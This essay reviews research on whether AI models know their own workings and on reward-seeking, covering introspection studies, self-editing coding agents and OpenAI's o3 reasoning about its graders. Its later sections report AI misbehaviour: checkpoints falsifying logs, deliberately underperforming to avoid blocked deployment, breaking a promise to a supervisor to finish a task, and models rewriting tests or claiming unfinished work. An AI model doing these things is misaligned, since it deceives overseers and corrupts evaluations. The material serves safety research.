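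In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for numerical answers. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes like size and ceiling height. A character chooses the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and size a weight of −20, he will usually choose a small flat with high ceilings.

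The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights these choices implied. The models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute in separate conversations, so they could not infer the weights from their own choices. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those implied by the choices.

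| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the control, which rules out guessing from common sense, for example that most people like high ceilings. The further training used half of the characters and the test used the other half, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. The training also helped with characters whose preferences were never in the fine-tuning, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues give about 0.80 as the highest such correlation found in people.

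An accurate report does not prove that the model examined itself. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model on choices may, as a side effect, have made it tend to state matching weights. Research summarised in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) makes this plausible. A very small change to a single layer of a network can be enough to make it report a new habit, and fine-tuning of this sort can act like a constant push in one direction. Such a push towards risk would affect both a model's choices and the words it uses about itself. The reports get worse when the habit appears only after a trigger, as one would expect if the push is not always there.

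### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and compares this with the model's own explanation. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92, while another determines that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

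The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide. Training scored the two abilities separately, and nothing required them to match. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so the model may also do something closer to its explanation that the researchers did not see.)

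The sum separates three things that a system might know about itself:

| Question | Answer for the sum | How an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | It answers 95 | Give it more sums |
| Which part does it? | A rough estimate and a calculation of the last digit | Alter these parts and see whether the answer changes |
| Which part earned the score? | Not known | Compare training runs in which the parts differ |

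Plunkett's models could partly answer the first question. Their reports described how ceiling height affected their choices, but not which weights or layers produced the effect. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that could accurately report "I run to the right" would still not know which of its parts produced that behavior, or that the reward had come from the coin.

### Injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can detect anything about its own processing. As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which left a pattern that represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

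With the best placement and strength of injection, the model detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring the injection from its own text. Lindsey also requires that the model represent the state as its own, because an injected pattern can make a model write "love" without the model detecting the pattern. The evidence that the model meets this requirement is indirect, and Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

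In another experiment, similar to the one with swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations just before the word, the model described it as intentional. The model was evidently using its earlier activations, which is more than Johansson's participants seem to have done, but it could not detect the tampering.

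Other researchers have repeated the main result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports tests of 821 concepts, with no false alarms in 30 control trials of one model and 50 of another. With so few controls, a true false-alarm rate of 5% could easily have gone unnoticed. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also finds the effect, but cites work in which models could not reliably tell changes to their activations from matching changes to the text they were reading. So the models may have a general ability to detect anything unusual. That could be useful, but a system would need much more to identify which of its parts was responsible.

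### Why the results conflict

Some recent experiments found that training made self-reports worse. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked to list its constraints, the model named fewer than before, and its average score fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A version trained with a reward for avoiding the ingredients scored only 0.07. The reward ignored context, so this version learned to suppress the words themselves, which made them hard to list. The problem was specific to listing, since the model's statements about individual ingredients predicted its behaviour better than a program that read its activations did.

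*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. The descriptions were stable when researchers asked again, but they predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as that of the model giving them. This repeats Nisbett and Wilson's finding about observers. The models may have learned from text how AI assistants in general behave. Self-knowledge is itself a part that training has to build, and ordinary training is unlikely to build it because it doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies.

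Other studies do find an advantage for the model itself:

- *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same data.
- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped a separate program to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones.
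- *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models that learned to explain themselves from a fixed set of examples. As their behaviour drifted away from the examples, the explanations followed the behaviour.

The drift result is the hardest to attribute to general knowledge about AI assistants, because the explanations tracked a change that the examples did not contain. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to judge self-reports by whether making a decision and reporting on it share computational structure inside the network. If they do, the report is more than a separately stored fact that happens to be true.

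The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because models seem to do best when asked about a specific habit or answer and worst when asked to describe their general character. But no model in these experiments was asked which of its habits had earned reward in training.

### Agents that edit their own code

Some agents do get their test results and can read the parts that researchers are varying. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for ordinary software, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on tests instead. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. The system then repeats four steps:

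1. It picks an agent from an archive.
2. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new version still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive along with its score.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step in which the agent reviews its own solutions. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the language model stayed the same. The gains therefore came from the code around it. In one case, an agent raised its score without solving the task the score was supposed to measure.

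These agents receive their own scores, which normally go only to the selection process. But they still get only one score for a whole version, and that score is noisy. If two equally good agents each attempt 60 independent tasks and solve half on average, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about 9 percentage points. A five-point gain after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit helped.

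An agent's score is also an imperfect guide to whether its future versions will be any good. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that progress in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on skill at programming going together with skill at self-modification. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops this assumption. According to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it judges an agent by the pooled results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. In this invented example, each agent attempts 60 tasks:

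| | Tasks it solves | First descendant | Second descendant | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 30 | 26 | 25 | 81 of 180 (45%) |
| Agent Y | 27 | 33 | 36 | 96 of 180 (53%) |

X is the better programmer, but its edits make its descendants worse, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose Y as the next parent. It draws a random value from the plausible range for each clade and picks the highest. This gives clades with few results a chance even when their pooled scores are lower, since they may just have been unlucky.

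Wang and colleagues reported that their system produced better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true value as an ancestor would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's original machine. But that value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so an agent cannot find it by reading its own code. The value is also for the whole agent, and Y's descendants may inherit one excellent edit together with several useless ones.

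### What removing a part measures

To find out which of Y's edits helped, a researcher could remove one and run the tests again. This works well if the edits' effects add together. But parts P and Q might be backups for each other, so that the score is 10 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing only one leaves the score at 10, so someone who tested each part separately would conclude that neither does anything, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

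In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that part arrives:

$$\text{value of } i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \left[v(\text{earlier parts and } i) - v(\text{earlier parts})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts and $v$ is the score for a given set of them. P adds 10 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its value is the average, 5. Q's value is also 5, and the two values add up to the full 10.

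Two parts that work only together get the same values:

| | Score with both | With one | With neither | Cost of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Partners | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An engineer who wants to delete unnecessary code needs to know how much the score drops when a part is removed, since one backup can be removed safely but neither partner can. Someone who wants to divide the 10 points among the parts needs the Shapley value. Like Fisher's average effect, it is an average over contexts, so it changes when the contexts change. Adding a third backup to P and Q lowers P's value to about 3.3, although P itself is the same. Calculating the value exactly requires the score for every combination of parts, and 20 parts have more than a million combinations.

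Nisbett and Wilson's reading experiment included a version without either passage, in case each passage could make up for the loss of the other. If the two had been perfect backups, half the effect of removing both would have shown up in the average difference between versions with and without each passage. That difference was less than 0.1 for each passage, so the hidden effect could have been at most about 0.2 points, apart from sampling error.

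The choice of score matters as well. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it began the line. When they suppressed the concept, Claude ended the line with "habit", which also rhymed and made sense. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the last word, but it would not change a score based only on whether the line rhymes.

All these tests measure what a part contributes now, which can differ from the credit it received in training. P may have raised the score from 0 to 10 early on and received a lot of credit, but once Q has learned to do the same job, removing P would not lower the score. A weight that happened to start at a useful value may have received no credit, even though the rest of the network came to depend on it.

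The finished network does not contain enough information to reconstruct this history. A weight of 0.7 may have started at 0.2 and risen by 0.5, or it may have started at 0.7 and never changed. If all the other weights are the same, the two networks are identical, and a model could not distinguish them even with complete access to its own weights. Researchers can if they saved copies of the weights during training. The copies would show how much credit the weight received, but not whether that credit was correct. To find out whether training would have succeeded without P, researchers would have to train the network again without it, because Q might then learn the job sooner.

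## What systems do once they can guess how they are graded, from 2022

A language model cannot work out from its weights which of its parts earned credit in training. But the text it learned from usually includes a lot about how companies train language models and about the workings of graders, the programs, models or people that produce the scores. A capable model might therefore guess what will score well on a task, much as a student can guess what an examiner wants without seeing the marking scheme.

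In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, predicted that models would learn to aim at high ratings if companies trained them on a wide range of tasks with human ratings. Cotra called this "playing the training game" and argued that training would favour it wherever honesty would lower a model's ratings. Suppose a model writes a report with a flaw that the raters won't notice unless the model admits it. A model that aims at honesty would admit the flaw and get a lower rating than a model that aims at high ratings and doesn't mention it.

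In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith asked why a model would aim at high scores. It might want reward for its own sake, or it might want something else and seek reward so that training does not change its goals. He was mainly concerned about models that seek reward in order to gain power later, which he called schemers. He had little evidence from real models, but he put the probability that ordinary training would produce a schemer at about 25%, assuming that the model has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme.

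Even a model that guessed perfectly how it is graded would know only the criterion, and not which of its parts help to meet it. Suppose a model correctly concludes that hidden tests will check its code. It can write similar tests and predict its score, so it no longer matters much that the real score goes elsewhere and arrives late. But it still cannot tell whether its habit of re-reading the task makes passing more likely, or whether its reasoning about the grader, which is also one of its parts, does.

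### What o3 wrote about its graders

In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that such reasoning had become more common while the company trained its model o3. They studied a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. They called the reasoning "metagaming", after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game, and used the term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Given an impossible programming task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer.

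In some of this reasoning, the model considered whether the task was an alignment test. The share of outputs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this training did not include alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

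How often the model remarked on being evaluated also depended on the incentives. In one test, the model answered questions after learning that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. These remarks became much more common in that test during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not see this increase when they changed the test so that a low score would block deployment.

Later safety training had very different effects on different tests:

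| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The large drop for falsified logs could mean that the model became honest for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, though these samples came from different models.

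Critics object that it is hard to separate a task's story from what lies outside it. They argue that anyone given an artificial puzzle will wonder who wrote it and why, and that a model that reasons about this is making sensible inferences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept part of this. They describe metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that does no harm in itself, and they found no sign that o3 had taken on a malicious character. In one of their tests, the model considered more and more ideas about what might earn reward as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start.

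### An instruction and a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test of o3 in which the prompt asks for an even number, but an attached line of data suggests that an odd number will earn the reward. A checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) from late in o3's capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

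The model did not follow the hint when the researchers labelled the number a "cost" or a "loss" instead of a reward, and it followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" more as training went on. This is evidence against the explanation that the model assumes such a conspicuous hint must be there for a reason. The late checkpoint also worked out a hint written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted.

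One reader of the post argued that a schemer would not take such obvious bait, because doing so would reveal its misalignment, so the model probably wanted reward for its own sake. The author replied that a model with a long-term aim might also have picked up a habit of seeking reward, since that worked in training, and might expect no serious consequences if the researchers noticed. The test is some evidence against a careful schemer, but if the model has little to lose, the test can't show whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

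Another weakness of a hint in the prompt is that a capable model may recognise the test and do what the user asks only because it believes the real grader rewards that. The model would look obedient but would be reward-seeking, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers set in a fictional world. In one such world, OpenAI's grader rewards code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The researchers then trained a model to predict the text of these documents.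 The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, because the model being trained might have imitated that behavior.

Changing one belief was not enough to show whom a model was trying to please. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an invented EU law that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and wrote list comprehensions. A model could likewise follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

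Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. For the first copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions and another authority, such as users, prefers ordinary loops. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the researchers define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

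Here $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the feature appears in the outputs of the copy for which the grader $G$ prefers it and the opposing authority $D$ prefers its opposite. Three invented models show what the gap can separate:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
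|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Likes comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

With only the first copy, nobody could distinguish the model that follows the grader from the one that likes comprehensions.

A plain difference in rates is misleading when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time, because the rate has little room to rise. For most results Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log-odds:

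$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the grader gap. Rates of 80% and 30% give a difference of 2.2. Rates of 99% and 90% are only nine points apart but give 2.4, because the odds of seeing the feature are 11 times as high in one copy as in the other.

The full design uses four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. It also uses three choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, that don't affect how well a program works on ordinary tasks. Six pairs of authorities, three choices of style and two directions make 36 trained copies for every checkpoint. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half about each authority in its pair.

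### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 follows, so a result for o3 can't show that the method works. Højmark and colleagues therefore first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

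The version that pleased users did less well, slightly favouring the grader over users on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how they trained it, because the original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader even more and the training had moved it towards users on all four sets. That is plausible, but it means how the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence than whether one version's gap is above or below zero.

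The other check used models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks graded by automatic tests. Both had learned to change the tests instead of solving the tasks. The table gives the grader gap for list comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

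| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

If a model had learned only to change tests, we would not expect it to write its lists differently. The larger gap suggests that the training made the grader's preferences matter more in general. Redwood Research also had the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the results. The small numbers for Kimi K2.5 are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a different company made the model.

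### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the capabilities training. They used 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these also involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

Averaged over all 14, the gaps in the grader's favour over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training. The researchers estimated a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that each of these gaps was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%.

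These probabilities account for the limited number of outputs but not for differences between training runs, because Højmark and colleagues trained each copy only once. When they repeated one case five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates were all between 82% and 86%. This is reassuring, but the five runs shared most of their documents.

The most serious rival explanation is that the late checkpoint recalled the documents more often. It mentioned their content in its reasoning more often than the early checkpoint did. Among the longest fifth of outputs on the ten added sets, the share that mentioned it rose from roughly 1% to 11%. A model that recalls the grader's preference more often will follow it more often, even if it gives the grader's approval no more weight than before.

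The comparisons between the other authorities don't rule this out. Suppose o3 had favoured the grader all along and had no preference between users and EU law. Better memory would then widen the grader gap and leave the gap between users and EU law at zero, which is roughly what the researchers found.

Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only outputs that recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each authority. This is the right comparison, but it uses little data. On the ten added sets, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, and on several it kept none. The researchers conclude that memory explains only part of the rise.

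They also considered whether the late checkpoint might find it more believable for a grader to care about quotation marks than for OpenAI's leadership to. When they asked the checkpoints how realistic the documents seemed, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for all authorities. They call this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much the model absorbs from training on that document. They have not yet tested the grader against an authority more closely connected to programming, such as Python's official style guide. If the model followed the style guide instead, its apparent loyalty to the grader might come from associating graders with code.

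All of this evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. If researchers didn't find reward-seeking in another model, that result would also be hard to interpret, because the method had to be adjusted many times before it worked reliably.

### A promise to a supervisor

Using the wrong quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about honesty. Some describe a world where the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others describe a world where the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

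They tested the trained copies on a programming task that requires a restricted tool. To get access, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
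| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one output from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code and would fail an unfinished task. It made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this output as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the 87% figure does not mean that they made it dishonest. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to promises. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate.

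An observer who tested only the late copy with the honest grader would see it keep its promise 91% of the time. They could not tell from that result that the other copy, from the same checkpoint, almost always broke it. The checkpoints had not gone through safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports, so it doesn't depend on one scenario.

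### Why varied tasks could favour reasoning about reward

Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants is useful in almost any task. A simple model shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of $T$ attempts, spread evenly over $N$ kinds of task. A network can learn a separate habit for each kind of task, but it improves each habit only by practising that kind. Let the average score from habits be

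$$S_{\text{habits}} = \frac{T/N}{T/N + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts it takes to reach half the maximum score on one kind of task. Reasoning about the grader is harder to learn and never works perfectly, but every attempt provides practice:

$$S_{\text{grader}} = q \times \frac{T}{T + M}$$

Here $q$ is the best score this reasoning can reach, and $M$ is the number of attempts it takes to get halfway there. Suppose $T = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$, $M = 2{,}000$ and $q = 0.9$.

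| Kinds of task | Score from habits | Score from reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

Habits do better than reasoning about the grader with up to 33 kinds of task, and worse with more. The model assumes that habits don't carry over between tasks, that the network can guess the grader equally well in all of them, and that training strengthens whatever scores highest. Real habits partly carry over, so the table exaggerates the effect of task variety.

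A third strategy is to work out what the user wants and do it. This also improves with every attempt. If it is as easy to learn as reasoning about the grader and works equally well, it too scores 0.75, however many kinds of task there are. A greater variety of tasks therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions.

Mistakes by the grader can break the tie in favor of the network that guesses what the grader will reward. If the grader rewards something other than what the user wants in 4% of tasks, and a network that tries to do what the user wants earns nothing on those, that network's score falls to 0.72. Complicated grading can have the opposite effect. If the grader is so hard to predict that $q$ falls to 0.8 for the guessing network, that network scores only 0.67 and would do better to carry out the task as the user intended.

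### Different things a fitness-seeker could want

Aims other than reward can also lead an AI to succeed in training. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 Redwood Research post, Alex Mallen uses the title term for a wider family of AIs and describes three types. One wants a high reward for the current episode (one complete attempt at a task). Another wants the training program to reinforce each of its individual actions as strongly as possible. A third wants its developers to deploy it, whatever its reward.

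Many training methods reinforce an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards. Suppose three actions in a row earn rewards of 5, 0 and 10. The reward for the episode is 15, and the returns of the three actions are 15, 10 and 10. At the second action, an AI that optimizes its return is maximizing a different number from an AI that optimizes the reward for the episode. But both make the same choice, because the second action can't change the 5 points already earned.

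The two aims can lead to different choices if the training program discounts later rewards. Suppose it halves a reward's value for each step of delay, and the AI can have 5 points now or 8 points one step later. The return is 5 for taking the points now and 4 for waiting, so an AI aiming for a high return takes the 5, while one aiming for a high reward for the episode waits for the 8.

Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an answer, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. If that reward is 10 and there is no discounting, the return of every action and the reward for the episode are both 10. Training then can't distinguish an AI that seeks return from one that seeks the episode's reward.

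An AI that wants to be deployed usually behaves like one that wants a high score, since companies prefer to deploy models that score well. In OpenAI's test where a high score blocks deployment, however, the AI that wants to be deployed gets some questions wrong on purpose, while the one that wants a high score answers correctly. The released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of its outputs on this test, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment were part of the reason. But a reward-seeker might also get questions wrong on purpose if it guessed that the real grader was looking for this kind of strategy.

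The grader gap doesn't separate these aims either, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else.

### One aim or many habits

All of these descriptions assume that a model has some general aim, but many local habits might explain its behaviour equally well. Some users report that current models claim success for unfinished work, and keep doing so after the user objects. A model that aimed for the user's approval would stop. The behaviour looks more like a habit that earned reward in training and continues where it no longer helps. On this view, such models are more like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin than like a system that has worked out how it is graded.

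The experiments with two copies are the best reply to the view that this behavior is only habit. Training could not have given o3 a habit of using whichever quotation marks a fictional grader would later prefer, yet the late checkpoint changed its style to suit new information about the grader. Habits may still explain most of what models do in everyday use. Højmark and colleagues claim to have measured reward-seeking only on their own coding tasks, and say that a model may be reward-seeking in some settings and not in others.

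Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

Reasoning about the grader became more common during o3's training, but it may not have helped the model to score well, because a trait that doesn't help can spread alongside one that does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful cheating during that training, so the reasoning can't have spread mainly by helping the model to cheat. It may have helped with honest work, or it may have accompanied some other improvement.

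As Højmark and colleagues report, Anthropic has tested this more directly in its model Claude Fable 5. The researchers found and suppressed a pattern in the network's internal activity that represents the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward on training tasks, so the pattern contributed to its score. Anthropic describes the changes in behaviour as mostly superficial changes in style and presentation. Counts based on what models write miss some awareness of the grader. In Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, Anthropic detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
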